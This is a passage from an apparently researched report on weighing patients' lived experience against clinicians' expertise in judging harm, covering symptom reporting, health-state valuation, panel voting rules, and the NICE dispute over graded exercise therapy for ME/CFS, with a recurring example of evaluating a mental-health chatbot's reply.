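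Filis and colleagues also state that clinicians gave the higher grade in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, but their table contradicts this. Midway through treatment in one arm of the trial, 11.4 per cent of all patients reported no nausea although their clinicians had recorded some. Those clinicians weren't necessarily wrong, because they were grading the whole treatment cycle and the patients were describing only the past week.

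The National Cancer Institute has since produced a version of its scale for patients, the PRO-CTCAE. In *Validity and Reliability of the U.S. National Cancer Institute's Patient-Reported Outcomes Version*, Dueck, Mendoza and colleagues (2015) explain that patients themselves can report 78 of the 790 side effects on the clinicians' scale. The new version covers these with 124 questions about the past seven days, such as how often the patient vomited or how bad the pain was at its worst.

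Dueck and colleagues tested the questions on 975 patients. Some patients answered 49 of the questions again on the next working day, and 36 of those reached the researchers' threshold for reliability, an ICC of 0.7. Of the 124 questions, 119 passed at least one test of validity, but the tests were lenient, since a statistically significant correlation of 0.1 with a related measure could be enough.

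Patients and physicians still disagree about symptoms when they use matching scales. In *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors*, patients used the PRO-CTCAE, the patient version of the scale clinicians use to grade side effects, but their reports agreed with their physicians' little more than chance would predict for all twelve symptoms (kappa between 0 and 0.15).

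It is harder to show that patients suffer because clinicians miss their symptoms. Ooki, Morita and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreement between patient‐ and physician‐reported outcomes on symptomatic adverse events*, followed people with advanced bowel cancer. Physicians had recorded trouble sleeping in one of the 67 patients who reported it. Patients whose reports agreed with their doctor's less than half the time died at 2.31 times the rate of the others. But nearly every disagreement was over a symptom the patient reported and the doctor hadn't recorded, so the low-agreement patients had more symptoms and may simply have been sicker.

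Better evidence comes from a randomised trial by Basch, Schrag and colleagues (2025), *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment*, which assigned 52 cancer practices either to usual care or to weekly symptom surveys that alerted staff when a symptom was severe or getting worse. The surveys made no difference to survival among the 1,191 patients (hazard ratio 0.99), although an earlier trial with 766 patients had found a gain of five months. But patients in the survey group averaged 1.02 emergency visits in the first year, compared with 1.30 under usual care, and their physical functioning took longer to deteriorate (a median of 12.6 months, compared with 8.5). The patients' reports therefore gave clinicians useful information they would otherwise have lacked.

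### How bad a condition is to live with

Patients report more symptoms than clinicians record, but they don't always rate their condition as worse than outsiders do. Health economists measure how bad a condition is by giving it a value on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. In the time trade-off method, people say how many years of full health they would value as much as ten years with the condition. Someone who answers eight gives the condition a value of 0.8.

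*Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* describes a meta-analysis in which patients and the public valued hypothetical health states almost identically. But patients valued their own health state more highly than the public valued a hypothetical one. Mental health may be an exception. According to *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, people who have had mental health problems may give states of poor mental health lower values than the public does, at least when the states are hypothetical.

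Clinicians don't always share patients' values. In 1999 Saroj Saigal and colleagues asked Canadian neonatologists, neonatal nurses, parents and teenagers to value the lives of imaginary children with disabilities. About half of the teenagers had been extremely small at birth. The professionals gave the most severely disabled children's lives lower values than the parents and teenagers did.

There are two main explanations for why patients give higher values. One is that patients adapt by learning new skills, changing what they do and expecting different things from life. The other is that outsiders misimagine the condition, because they picture what the patient has lost and forget the rest of the patient's day. Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2017), in *Are preferences over health states informed?*, developed a test for misimagining that compares what the public expects an illness to do to people's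 lives with what patients report.

In a 2005 study, Jason Riis and colleagues gave pocket computers to 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 healthy people, and asked them about their mood several times a day for a week. The dialysis patients were in about as good a mood as the healthy people, who had expected life on dialysis to be much more miserable. The patients had apparently adapted to dialysis, and the healthy people had failed to foresee that they would.

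Some of the gap may also come from how health states are measured. In *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011) proposed that the choice of method accounts for most of it. In the meta-analysis, patients gave imaginary states lower values than the public did when researchers used the time trade-off method. A patient who has been very ill may also use the scale differently from someone whose worst illness was a bad cold.

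The estimated size of a harm can depend greatly on whose values are used. Suppose a drug leaves someone with a condition that the public values at 0.6 and patients value at 0.8, where 1 is full health. Over ten years, the loss is equivalent to four years of healthy life by the public's values but only two by the patients'. It seems unfair for the drug to look less harmful only because patients worked hard to adapt, and using their values also leaves out how bad the first months were.

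The organisers' choice of patients also matters. In 2006 Dylan Smith and colleagues reported that people whose colostomies had been reversed valued life with a colostomy less than current colostomy patients did. Mercer remembers that being handed a phone number stung and that the hurt passed, but someone in a crisis now might describe it differently.

Official bodies disagree about whose values to use. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* notes that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and its Dutch counterpart use the public's values, partly because the public pays for health care. A Swedish agency prefers patients' values, because patients know what the condition is like. *Whom should we ask?* found arguments for one side or the other in 82 articles. More data on patients and the public can't settle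 whose values to use, because that is partly a question of who should have a say.

### The case for expertise by experience

People who have lived with a harm can also notice effects that researchers never thought to measure. For years, trials of rheumatoid arthritis treatments mainly measured swollen joints, pain and disability. After patients began attending the international meetings held to decide what these trials should measure, they drew attention to fatigue, and researchers later agreed to measure it.

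Lived experience can also change how professionals understand a situation. In Larkin and colleagues' study of mental-health consultations, the young people steered the researchers away from the idea of telling someone in a crisis to take responsibility for their recovery. They preferred the practitioner to affirm that the person could do something to help, because "responsibility" can sound like blame.

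Another argument is about fairness. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. For example, a doctor might dismiss a patient's chest pain because the patient has a psychiatric diagnosis. This wrongs the patient and deprives the doctor of evidence. Larkin and colleagues cite Şerife Tekin's account of how the DSM-5 task force refused to include patients in its decisions because it thought they would make the process less objective.

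The best-known example of experts ignoring local knowledge comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster on the hills, and the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep. Officials expected the restrictions to last three weeks, because caesium in clay soils soon becomes unavailable to plants. But the hills had acid, peaty soils, where plants kept absorbing it, and some farms stayed under restrictions until 2012.

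The farmers knew how hill sheep behave, though not the soil chemistry. When scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test a treatment for the contaminated ground, the farmers warned that penned hill sheep would lose condition and spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. They had good reason to ask, but answering the question took laboratory work. Measurements later suggested that about half of the caesium was older than Chernobyl and came from sources that included weapons tests and the fire.

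Wynne's case is weaker evidence for patients' expertise than it may seem, because the farmers knew about sheep through their work, not from suffering a harm. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, whom Larkin and colleagues quote, call such people "experience-based experts" and argue that they belong to small specialist groups and "are not spread throughout the population".

### Objections that apply to both groups

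Critics ask who gets to speak for people with lived experience. *Being in a position to know* reports that people who organise mental healthcare were unsure whether someone must have had a mental illness to count, or how far they must have recovered. People who join panels may also be unusually healthy, articulate or angry.

*Why Should People with Lived Experience Be Included in the DSM Revision* concedes that no committee can represent everyone, but argues that the choice of members should depend on the committee's purpose. If the purpose is to give patients a fair say, organisers can invite people whom patients' groups have already chosen. If it is to discover what professionals have missed, they should recruit people with varied backgrounds.

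Technical experts have selection problems too. Clinicians learn from the patients who come to see them and keep coming back. In the chatbot case, the company wants to know whether the reply makes people put off seeking help. Haddad and Lowe have mostly met people who eventually sought help, as Mercer did, so none of the three has much experience of people who never did.

A second objection is that one person's story may not apply to anyone else. Larkin and colleagues reply that a person's account of depression is evidence that depression can feel that way, even if it feels different to the next patient. Researchers need many accounts to find out how common an experience is, and a psychiatrist's vivid memory of one patient can't show that either.

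People can also find it hard to describe their own experience. *Conceptualising Lived Experience in Mental Health Research*, whose author has lived experience, points out that someone in distress may hold contradictory beliefs and struggle to give a coherent account. Professionals can miss things too. *When psychiatry does not learn* cites an experiment in which psychiatrists who looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their first diagnosis were more likely to stick with a wrong one.

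The strongest objection is that living through a harm doesn't reveal what caused it. In 2020 Frances Wood and colleagues reported a trial of 60 people who had stopped taking cholesterol-lowering statins because of side effects. Each person spent some months on a statin, some on a placebo and some on no tablets, and rated their symptoms daily from 0 to 100. The average score was 8.0 without tablets, 15.4 on the placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The patients were right that they felt worse on the tablets, but about nine tenths of the increase also occurred with the placebo.

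Patients' suspicions shouldn't be dismissed, because they can reveal harms that professionals have played down. British guidance used to describe withdrawal symptoms from antidepressants as usually mild and brief, although many patients reported severe symptoms that lasted for months. NICE revised its guidance in 2019. A 2024 meta-analysis by Jonathan Henssler and colleagues found that 31 per cent of people who stopped an antidepressant had at least one withdrawal symptom, compared with 17 per cent of those who stopped a placebo. The placebo comparison helped to show how often the drugs themselves caused symptoms.

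Clinicians can't identify a cause from individual cases either, so technical experts have a clear advantage on questions of cause only when they have trials or other good comparisons. Haddad and Lowe have none for the chatbot's reply, so their training gives them only a small advantage over Mercer in judging why the man closed the window.

The table below suggests whose evidence to rely on by default for each part of a harm judgement. Evidence about a particular harm or panel can override these defaults.

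| Part of the judgement | Whose evidence usually bears on it most | What could overturn this |
|---|---|---|
| Did harm occur? | Lived-experience experts for what people feel, technical experts for what only a test can detect | Signs that people misunderstood the question, or that the test misses some cases |
| What caused it? | Technical experts who have trials or other good comparisons | The comparison left out the people or symptoms in dispute |
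| How likely is it? | Technical experts with data on large groups | The data rely on clinicians who miss many cases |
| How bad is it? | Lived-experience experts for what it is like, technical experts for the risk of death and the chance of recovery | The panel includes only people who have adapted, or patients' reports improve the forecasts |
| Who bears it? | Both: technical experts for records of who is affected, lived-experience experts for burdens that nobody records | A survey of the whole affected population |
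| Is it acceptable? | Neither group has special authority over values, but the people who bear the risk can say what they would accept | A law or a fair decision process gives the choice to someone else |

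## Reaching one decision from technical and lived-experience panels

Suppose the company recruits 30 psychiatrists and 10 former patients to vote on Joan Mercer's proposal to keep the chatbot's reply but add a question about what has happened. All 10 former patients and 12 of the psychiatrists (40 per cent) endorse it. Whether the proposal passes depends on how the company set up the panels and which voting rule it chose. What each group knew of the other's views may also have changed some of the votes.

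### One mixed panel or two

A single mixed panel is easier to run, but it can hide a split between the groups, and the larger group, usually the professionals, dominates the result. *The participation of lifeworld experts in Delphi processes* (Niederberger and Sonnberger, 2025) reviewed 100 Delphi studies that included patients. Other experts clearly outnumbered the patients in 54, and the numbers were roughly equal in 13. Only 26 papers gave results separately for each group, and none reported weighting the groups to make up for unequal numbers.

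Surveying panels separately can reveal differences that a mixed panel would hide. Tsiamis, Jorm and colleagues (2025), in *Setting Australian research priorities for child mental health clinical trials*, asked 27 parents and carers and 39 professionals to rate 391 possible priorities. The two panels' endorsement rates correlated at 0.66, so they ranked the items in a fairly similar order. But the parents and carers endorsed 36.3 per cent of the items, while the professionals endorsed only 19.4 per cent. The parents and carers endorsed 67 items that the professionals rejected, and the professionals endorsed one that the parents and carers rejected. Much of this disagreement arose because the parents and carers were more inclined to endorse items overall.

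Two panels may not be enough, because a single professional panel, like the one in the Australian study, could hide a split between clinicians and researchers. *The Discrepancies Between Researchers and the Community When Identifying Intervention Targets* (2025) compares four panels: people who had had eating disorders, people close to them, clinicians, and researchers. They judged 49 psychological processes twice, once as targets for early intervention and once as additions to existing treatment. Researchers endorsed 70 of the 98 resulting items significantly less often.

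Lived-experience panels aren't always the more generous ones. Encina-Zúñiga, Agrest and colleagues (2023), in *Development of mental health first-aid guidelines for depression*, asked panels in Argentina and Chile what members of the public should do to help someone with depression. In the first round the lived-experience panel endorsed 77.9 per cent of the statements on average and the professionals 79.7 per cent, but they disagreed sharply about a few:

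| Advice to the helper | Lived-experience panel | Professional panel |
|---|---|---|
| If the person feels weak or a failure, say you don't believe they are weak or at fault | 95.8% | 54.2% |
| If the person finds it hard to talk openly, mention services such as a telephone counselling line | 65.4% | 100% |

The final guidelines left out both. Encina-Zúñiga and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have found the reassurance too personal, or worried that it would trivialise the person's problems. The second row is similar to Mercer's complaint about being handed a phone number, although these panels were judging advice for friends and relatives.

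Organisers also have to decide which panel to assign people who belong to both groups. Tsiamis and colleagues let these people choose. In *Active involvement of people with lived experience of suicide in suicide research* (Krysinska, Ozols and colleagues, 2023), 14 of the 29 people on the researchers' panel had lived experience of suicide. Organisers can record both backgrounds and recalculate the results without people who have both, to see whether the gap between the panels widens.

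### Joint or separate meetings

Racine, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *'It just wasn’t going to be heard’*, compared three meetings in Cork about how to get more people with diabetes to attend eye screening. One meeting had ten people with diabetes, another had seven health professionals, and the third had six people with diabetes and eight professionals. The researchers randomly assigned the people with diabetes to meetings, but the professionals went to whichever one they could attend.

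All 14 people in the joint meeting said on a questionnaire at the end that they had felt comfortable expressing their opinions. But in telephone interviews over the next two weeks, people from that meeting said they had held back. Those with diabetes hadn't wanted to admit in front of professionals that they sometimes neglected their treatment. Professionals had worried that patients would recognise the cases they described, or confront them about waiting times. Some professionals also felt that their experience of caring for patients counted for little compared with the experience of having diabetes. The interviews are probably more reliable, because participants had filled in the questionnaire while still sitting together, and some groups had done it jointly.

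Holding back may have affected what the joint meeting produced. Racine, O Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *What and how do different stakeholders contribute to intervention development?*, counted how many of each meeting's new suggestions would be feasible in general practice. The count was 3 of 26 for the joint meeting, 7 of 26 for the patients' meeting and 7 of 32 for the professionals' meeting. Chance could easily explain that gap. The difference was even smaller in the share of all recommendations, including comments on existing proposals, that the final programme used. It used 19 of the joint meeting's 49, 23 of the patients' 51 and 24 of the professionals' 55.

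Joint meetings can also raise issues that professionals would have missed. For *Impact of patient involvement on clinical practice guideline development* (2018), Armstrong, Mullins and colleagues ran two panels to plan a guideline on a brain scan used in diagnosing dementia. They randomly assigned doctors to a panel of doctors alone or to one that also included four lay members: a person with mild cognitive impairment, two spouses of people with cognitive problems, and an advocate. The panels listed largely similar benefits and harms, but only the mixed panel proposed studying whether people would develop cognitive impairment by a particular time and how fast they would decline.

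Four professionals spoke 81 per cent of the words in the mixed panel. Four people also spoke 82 per cent in the doctors' panel, so the imbalance doesn't show that the professionals silenced the lay members. The mixed panel shows that a group can influence the result without saying much.

Both comparisons had only one meeting of each kind, so a few unusual participants could explain the results. The results give some support for starting with separate meetings, where people can speak freely, and then bringing the groups together to discuss the items they disagree about. A facilitator can present the reasons from each meeting without saying who gave them, so that a patient doesn't have to tell a doctor, for example, that she skips her tablets.

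### What each group sees of the other's scores

Panels that never meet can still influence each other through the summaries they see between rounds. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, which they ran within three Delphi studies of surgery. Two of the studies were meant to decide which outcomes trials should measure, and the third what to tell patients before an operation. Patients and professionals scored each item from 1 to 9. Before scoring again, half of each group saw only their own group's results and half saw both groups' results, shown separately.

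A group kept an item if at least 70 per cent of its members scored it from 7 to 9 and fewer than 15 per cent scored it from 1 to 3. The table shows how often patients and professionals made the same decision to keep or drop an item.

| Type of surgery | Agreement after seeing own group's scores | Agreement after seeing both groups' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 65% (30 of 46 items) | 74% (34 of 46) |
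| Breast reconstruction | 82% (28 of 34) | 94% (32 of 34) |
| Cancer of the oesophagus | 65% (19 of 29) | 78% (40 of 51) |

The last row compares different sets of items, because patients and professionals in that study who saw only their own group's scores received different second questionnaires, with just 29 items in common. A fairer comparison uses only those 29 items, where the average gap between patients' and professionals' mean scores was 0.40 of a point with own-group feedback and 0.23 with feedback from both groups. Seeing the other group's scores therefore seems to have brought the groups closer, but only slightly on a nine-point scale.

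*A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, a similar trial on prostate cancer by MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, found no meaningful difference between the strategies. After the first round, agreement rose from 91 to 92 per cent among people who saw their own group's scores, stayed at 90 per cent among those who saw both groups' scores separately, and rose from 84 to 87 per cent among those who saw a single combined summary. Agreement was high from the start, so there was little disagreement for feedback to remove. There were also only about 15 professionals in each arm. Of the participants who explained why they had changed a score, 51 per cent cited time to reflect and 33 per cent mentioned other people's scores, so some of the changes would probably have happened without feedback.

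Brookes and colleagues recommend showing everyone each group's scores separately. Niederberger and Sonnberger advise against it, because patients who know which scores came from professionals may defer to them. Their review didn't test this, but the surgery trials offer a partial check. In the bowel cancer study, the type of feedback changed whether patients kept an item in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for professionals. In the oesophageal study, it affected professionals more, at 19 per cent compared with 5 per cent for patients. Professionals who saw the patients' scores kept six items that were dropped by colleagues who hadn't seen them, and dropped one that those colleagues kept. So feedback doesn't always affect patients more, although with groups this small some of these changes will be due to chance.

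### Whether more agreement means a better decision

Brookes and colleagues point out that nobody can measure the accuracy of a list of important outcomes, because there is no correct list to compare it with. Their trials show that feedback can produce agreement, but they don't show that the resulting lists are better.

For example, in the first round patients gave passing blood after bowel surgery an average score of 7, and professionals gave it 5. In the second, 79 per cent of the patients who had seen only other patients' scores rated it essential, compared with 55 per cent of those who had also seen the professionals' scores. If the professionals knew that the symptom was seldom serious, the patients who lowered their scores may have been right. But if those patients assumed that doctors know best, the researchers lost the information they had recruited them to provide. The patients saw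 only numbers, so they couldn't tell why the professionals had scored it lower.

The patients who saw the professionals' scores may not have been following them at all. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed as more important than patients did, yet these patients were less likely than the others to call it essential (56 per cent, compared with 74). With just over 40 patients in each arm and 46 items, some large differences will arise by chance, and either of these differences could be one.

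The extra agreement also came mostly from dropping items. Across the bowel and breast studies, patients and professionals agreed on 58 of 80 items after seeing their own group's scores and on 66 after seeing both groups' scores. Of the eight additional agreements, seven were to drop an item and one was to keep one. Dropping items may suit researchers who need a short list of outcomes to measure in every trial. It is more worrying in a list of possible harms, because a dropped item may be one that only patients had noticed, as fatigue once was in arthritis trials.

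The company can guard against this by asking people to give reasons with their scores, and by keeping the first-round scores to see which group changed its scores. It can also show the final list to former patients who weren't on the panel and ask what is missing. If they keep naming items that the panel dropped in its second round, the panel probably gave up too much to reach agreement.

### Rules for the final decision

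Suppose the company had decided beforehand that a proposal needs 70 per cent support. These are the results for Mercer's proposal under four rules:

| Rule | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both panels must reach 70% | 40% and 100% | Fails |
| Pool all 40 people | 55% | Fails |
| Average the two panels' rates | 70% | Just passes |
| Either panel can approve it | 40% and 100% | Passes |

Requiring both panels to agree gives most of the control to the stricter panel. In the Australian study, the professionals endorsed 76 items, and 75 of them made the final list. The parents and carers could suggest items and perhaps influence the professionals between rounds, but their votes removed only one item from the professionals' list. An item on trials that prioritise the voice of children and parents failed even though the parents and carers had unanimously endorsed it. In the eating disorder study,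 low endorsement by a single panel kept out 16 items, and the researchers contributed to 12 of those cases.

Krysinska and colleagues' study shows how few votes can block a recommendation. It required 80 per cent support from both panels for each recommendation on involving people with lived experience in suicide research. The researchers blocked 14 statements that the lived-experience panel endorsed, and the lived-experience panel blocked one that the researchers endorsed. Seven of the 14 had the support of 23 of the 29 researchers, or 79.3 per cent, so one more vote would have passed each of them. The final guidelines say that lived-experience researchers should recognise the academic researcher's voice as equal to others', but the matching statement, that academics should recognise the lived-experience researcher's voice as equal, fell two votes short. Both panels had a stake in the result,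 since many of the blocked statements would have given academic researchers more work or less control, and people with lived experience stood to gain influence.

A few panel members can also gain a veto as their panel shrinks. In *Cultural adaptation of the mental health first aid guidelines for depression* (2020), Lu, Li and colleagues used the same 80 per cent rule in China. Over three rounds, their professional panel fell from 37 people to 23 and their lived-experience panel from 30 to 9. Any two of the nine people left on the lived-experience panel could then block a statement.

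The effect of requiring both panels to agree depends on what they must agree on. If both must find a chatbot's reply acceptable before the company uses it, either panel can block a reply it considers dangerous. But if both must find a reply harmful before the company withdraws it, one panel can keep a reply in use even when the other considers it dangerous. A cautious company should therefore require both panels to approve a reply, but let either panel have one withdrawn.

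Pooling all the votes gives control to the larger group. If there were 30 former patients and 10 psychiatrists instead of the reverse, and each group voted in the same proportions as before, pooled support for Mercer's proposal would rise from 55 to 85 per cent. Averaging the two panels' rates removes the effect of panel size, but with the original 10 former patients and 30 psychiatrists, it gives each former patient three times the influence of a psychiatrist. If one former patient changed her mind, the average would fall from 70 to 65 per cent and the proposal would fail. An average can also hide a deep split between the panels, so a report should give both panels' rates.

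None of these rules corrects for one panel giving higher ratings overall than the other. To do that, Tsiamis and colleagues used their last round to give everyone 100 points to divide among the remaining priorities in each area, then averaged the two panels' mean allocations. Nobody could rate everything highly, so a generous panel had no more influence than a strict one. This works for priorities because a research budget is limited, but it would be a mistake for harm because there is no fixed number of harmful replies. If former patients flag twice as many replies as psychiatrists do, they may be more easily alarmed, or they may be noticing real harms that the psychiatrists miss.

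Letting either panel flag a harm protects against that second possibility, but it produces more flags. In the Australian study, at least one panel supported 143 items, almost twice the 75 that both supported. Like a rule that acts on any single reviewer's flag, this approach is better for triggering a second review than for deciding a withdrawal.

The organisers can also divide authority by question, according to what each kind of evidence can show. Eighteen psychiatrists rejected Mercer's proposal. If their reason was that an extra question would delay the man's call to the crisis line, the company can test that by comparing users who get the question with users who don't. If the former patients say that a bare phone number feels like a dismissal, the psychiatrists shouldn't be able to outvote them on that. Whoever sets the company's policy would then weigh the two effects.

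The main danger of dividing authority is that whoever sorts the questions can decide the outcome. Labeling a question "clinical" may be enough to take it away from patients. The company should therefore publish the division before anyone votes and let both panels object to it. For the chatbot, it is probably safest to let either panel send a reply for review and then divide the questions in this way, because a second review is a small burden compared with missing a suicide risk.

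### When people with lived experience disagree

All these rules treat the lived-experience panel as if it had one view. The Australian panel consisted of parents and carers, so it couldn't show whether the children would have agreed. Krysinska and colleagues' panel was open to people who had attempted suicide, people bereaved by suicide and people who had cared for someone in a crisis. These groups may want researchers to do quite different things.

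An endorsement rate can hide a split within a panel. If five former patients call a proposal essential and five call it harmful, its endorsement rate is 50 per cent, the same as if the second five were unsure. Under a rule that requires both panels to agree, the proposal fails in both cases, and former patients as a group appear not to have wanted it.

In *Embracing dissensus in lived experience research*, Speyer and Ustrup (2025) draw on their own work as researchers with lived experience to propose a two-step approach. The first step is to look for true negations, where one person denies what the other asserts. The second is to clarify the purpose of the inquiry and use that purpose to decide whether to keep the differing views or look for a more general message.

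In the survey of adults who had used AI for mental-health support, some people ranked immediate connection to a human first and others ranked it last. They could all be right if each person was describing what would help them personally. Their answers conflict only if they meant what every user should get.

The company's next step depends on its purpose. If it wants to learn how a reply can go wrong, it should keep both accounts, because averaging them would hide two different ways of failing people. It could also have the chatbot ask the user which kind of help they want. But if it needs a default for someone in immediate danger who may not answer another question, it has to choose one response. Speyer and Ustrup's approach helps identify when such a choice is necessary, but not whose preference should prevail. The company would need evidence about which response keeps more people safe,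 and would have to decide how much distress to others it is willing to accept in return.

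## The dispute over exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome

In 2021 a committee of clinicians and patients in England had to choose between two conflicting accounts of graded exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome. Trials had found that the therapy was safe and helped moderately, but many patients said in surveys that it had made them worse.

Chronic fatigue syndrome, also called myalgic encephalomyelitis or ME/CFS, causes disabling fatigue, poor sleep and trouble thinking. It has no diagnostic test and no known cure. Many patients have post-exertional malaise, in which even slight physical or mental effort worsens their symptoms. Graded exercise therapy (GET) starts with an amount of activity the patient can manage and increases it in steps. Its designers assumed that patients stay ill partly because they have become unfit and avoid activity. If so, exercise should help, but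 if the illness itself limits a patient's energy, exceeding that limit could do harm.

### What the PACE trial found

NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, recommended graded exercise therapy (GET) for mild and moderate cases in 2007. The largest test of that advice was the PACE trial, which White, Goldsmith and colleagues (2011) reported in *Comparison of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise therapy*. They randomly assigned 641 patients from six specialist clinics to medical care, either alone or with one of three therapies: GET, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), or adaptive pacing, in which patients plan their activity to stay within their limits.

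After a year, patients in the GET group scored on average 3.2 points lower for fatigue, on a scale of 0 to 33, than those who had medical care alone. They scored 9.4 points higher for physical function, on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers counted differences of 2 points for fatigue and 8 points for physical function as clinically useful.

| After one year | GET | Medical care alone |
|---|---|---|
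| Improved by a useful amount on both scales | 61% | 45% |
| Within the normal range on both scales | 28% | 15% |
| Had a serious adverse reaction to treatment | 2 of 160 | 2 of 160 |

The "normal range" was generous, because a patient could enter the trial with a physical function score of 65, but a score of 60 counted as normal. The researchers had also dropped their original, stricter definition of improvement before they saw the results. When they applied it in 2016, 21 per cent of the GET group had improved, compared with 10 per cent under medical care alone. GET did better under both definitions, but the number of patients it seemed to help depended heavily on the cut-off.

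The patients rated themselves and knew which treatment they were getting, so hope may have influenced their scores. Before treatment, 70 per cent of the GET group were confident it would help, compared with 41 per cent of those who had medical care alone. But 72 per cent of the adaptive pacing group were confident too, and they did no better than patients who had medical care alone. The GET group also walked further in six minutes, which is harder to explain by hope.

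### How the NICE committee decided

NICE appointed a committee of 20 to revise its guideline. According to NICE's *Committee membership list*, the chair was a children's intensive-care consultant and the vice-chair a professor of palliative medicine, so neither specialised in the illness. The others were 13 professionals, including doctors, a physiotherapist and a psychologist, and five lay members. Charles Shepherd, medical adviser to a patients' charity, joined as a co-opted member. NICE (2021) told the health department that it usually appoints two lay members, and that it had reviewed the appointments after receiving more than 1,700 concerns about impartiality.

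The committee met 31 times and considered 12 randomised trials of GET. It used GRADE, a standard system for rating the certainty of evidence from very low to high, and rated all the GET evidence low or very low. One reason was that patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own symptoms. Another was "indirectness", meaning that the people in a trial may not match the people the guideline is for. The committee had made post-exertional malaise essential to the diagnosis, but many trials hadn't required it. NICE's reviewers tried accepting trials in which 95 per cent of patients had the symptom, and the ratings stayed the same.

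The committee also reviewed interview studies of patients' experiences, called for further evidence, and commissioned research with children and with severely ill people. NICE's *Rationale and impact* bases the exercise advice on the harms patients reported and the committee's own experience of what happens when people exceed their limits. The benefits in the trials seemed small and short-lived by comparison.

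The guideline therefore told clinicians not to offer GET at all, or any other exercise programme as a cure. Patients who want to exercise can still have a personalised programme supervised by a specialist physiotherapist or occupational therapist. The guideline kept CBT as a way to manage symptoms, but not as a cure.

### Resignations, a pause and a round table

Seventy-four organisations submitted 4,037 comments on the draft. Patients' groups broadly welcomed the advice against GET, while several professional groups said that the therapy helped some patients and that clinics might close without it.

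The committee reached its recommendations by consensus, without voting. Three of its clinicians resigned on 26 July 2021, after it had agreed the whole guideline. Shepherd, who was on the other side of the argument, left four days later. In the ME Association's *MEA statement re the development of the new NICE guideline on ME/CFS* (2021), he explained that NICE had stood him down over conflicts of interest after a complaint about social media posts.

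NICE halted publication on 17 August, the day before the guideline was due. It told the health department in a briefing that the committee had followed the rules, but that professional groups would not support the guideline, so it would not be used. *Turning a Corner in ME/CFS Research* objects that such a withdrawal was unprecedented and that NICE's procedures did not provide for it.

On 18 October, NICE brought the medical royal colleges, patients' charities and others together under an independent chair. NICE's *Roundtable discussion* (2021) records that everyone agreed personalised exercise plans had a place, but that people meant different things by "GET". NICE said it would consider clarifying its definition. It published the guideline later that month and still advised against GET.

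### The critique and NICE's reply

In *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*, White, Abbey and colleagues (2023), a group of 51 clinicians and academics, argued that the NICE committee had departed from normal scientific standards in eight ways. In *NICE guideline on ME/CFS*, Barry, Kelley and colleagues (2024) replied that the critics had misread the guideline or the process behind it. Both groups were defending their own work, as White had led the PACE trial and Barry had chaired the committee. Even the outside experts the committee had consulted were split. Mujtaba Husain signed the critique, and Jonathan Edwards co-wrote a response to it.

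One of the critics' best points is that the committee used only the longest follow-up from each trial, which for PACE was two and a half years after patients joined. By then the groups no longer differed, but 44 per cent of the patients had received further therapy, often one that their group had not originally received. White and colleagues argue that comparing the groups at that stage can't show whether GET worked, and that the committee ignored the clear benefit at one year. They add that the patients who had GET kept their gains while the others caught up.

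Barry and colleagues reply that NICE chose the rule before looking at the evidence, and that long-term results matter most in a long-term illness. They also cite exploratory analyses of two large trials suggesting that the extra treatment didn't explain why the difference disappeared. Even so, the committee could have considered the results at both dates. If the one-year benefit was real, GET helped people improve sooner, which matters even if others catch up.

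The choice of date also affects how good the evidence looks. A 2019 review by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, rated the evidence that exercise reduces fatigue as moderate at the end of treatment but very low in the long term. A 2022 review by Chou and colleagues, which the critics cite in their support, gives some support to each side. It found small to moderate benefits but rated the evidence as low and the reporting of harms as limited.

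The argument has continued. In *The revised NICE ME/CFS guideline*, Garner, Chalder and colleagues accuse NICE of assessing diagnostic criteria with a tool meant for guidelines. In December 2024 Cochrane abandoned a planned update of its exercise review, citing a lack of resources and new research.

### What counts as harm in a trial

A patient could feel that GET had made them worse without counting as harmed in PACE. The researchers asked patients to rate the change in their health on a seven-point scale, but grouped "a little worse" with "no change" and "a little better". By this measure, no more than 9 per cent of any group got worse. A fall in physical function counted as a "serious deterioration" only if it was at least 20 points and showed up at two assessments in a row. Assessments took place at 12, 24 and 52 weeks, so a patient who spent two weeks in bed between assessments might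 appear only among the non-serious adverse events, which were common.

The GET group had more serious adverse events than the group with medical care alone (p = 0.043). Three independent specialists, who didn't know the patients' treatments, decided which events were serious. They then learned the treatments and judged that these hadn't caused the events, so the PACE researchers dismissed the difference. The difference may well be due to chance, since the researchers made many comparisons. But comparing the totals is still useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about cause.

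The critics also cite a meta-analysis of ten trials, in which patients given graded exercise therapy (GET) were no more likely than patients in comparison groups to quit treatment or to rate their health as worse. More of the GET patients dropped out of follow-up, 11 per cent compared with 7, and nobody knows how they fared. Even if GET had harmed all of them, that 11 per cent would be far below the rates of harm reported in patient surveys.

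Researchers could settle much of this dispute by reanalysing the old trials with "a little worse" as a separate category, and by running new trials that record symptoms weekly and measure activity with a wearable device.

### Who answers patient surveys

In 2011 Tom Kindlon, a patient advocate, combined eight surveys with 4,338 responses about graded exercise therapy (GET). Overall, 51 per cent said it had made them worse, but the figure ranged from 28 to 82 per cent across surveys. Barry and colleagues cite a study in which up to 74 per cent reported harm.

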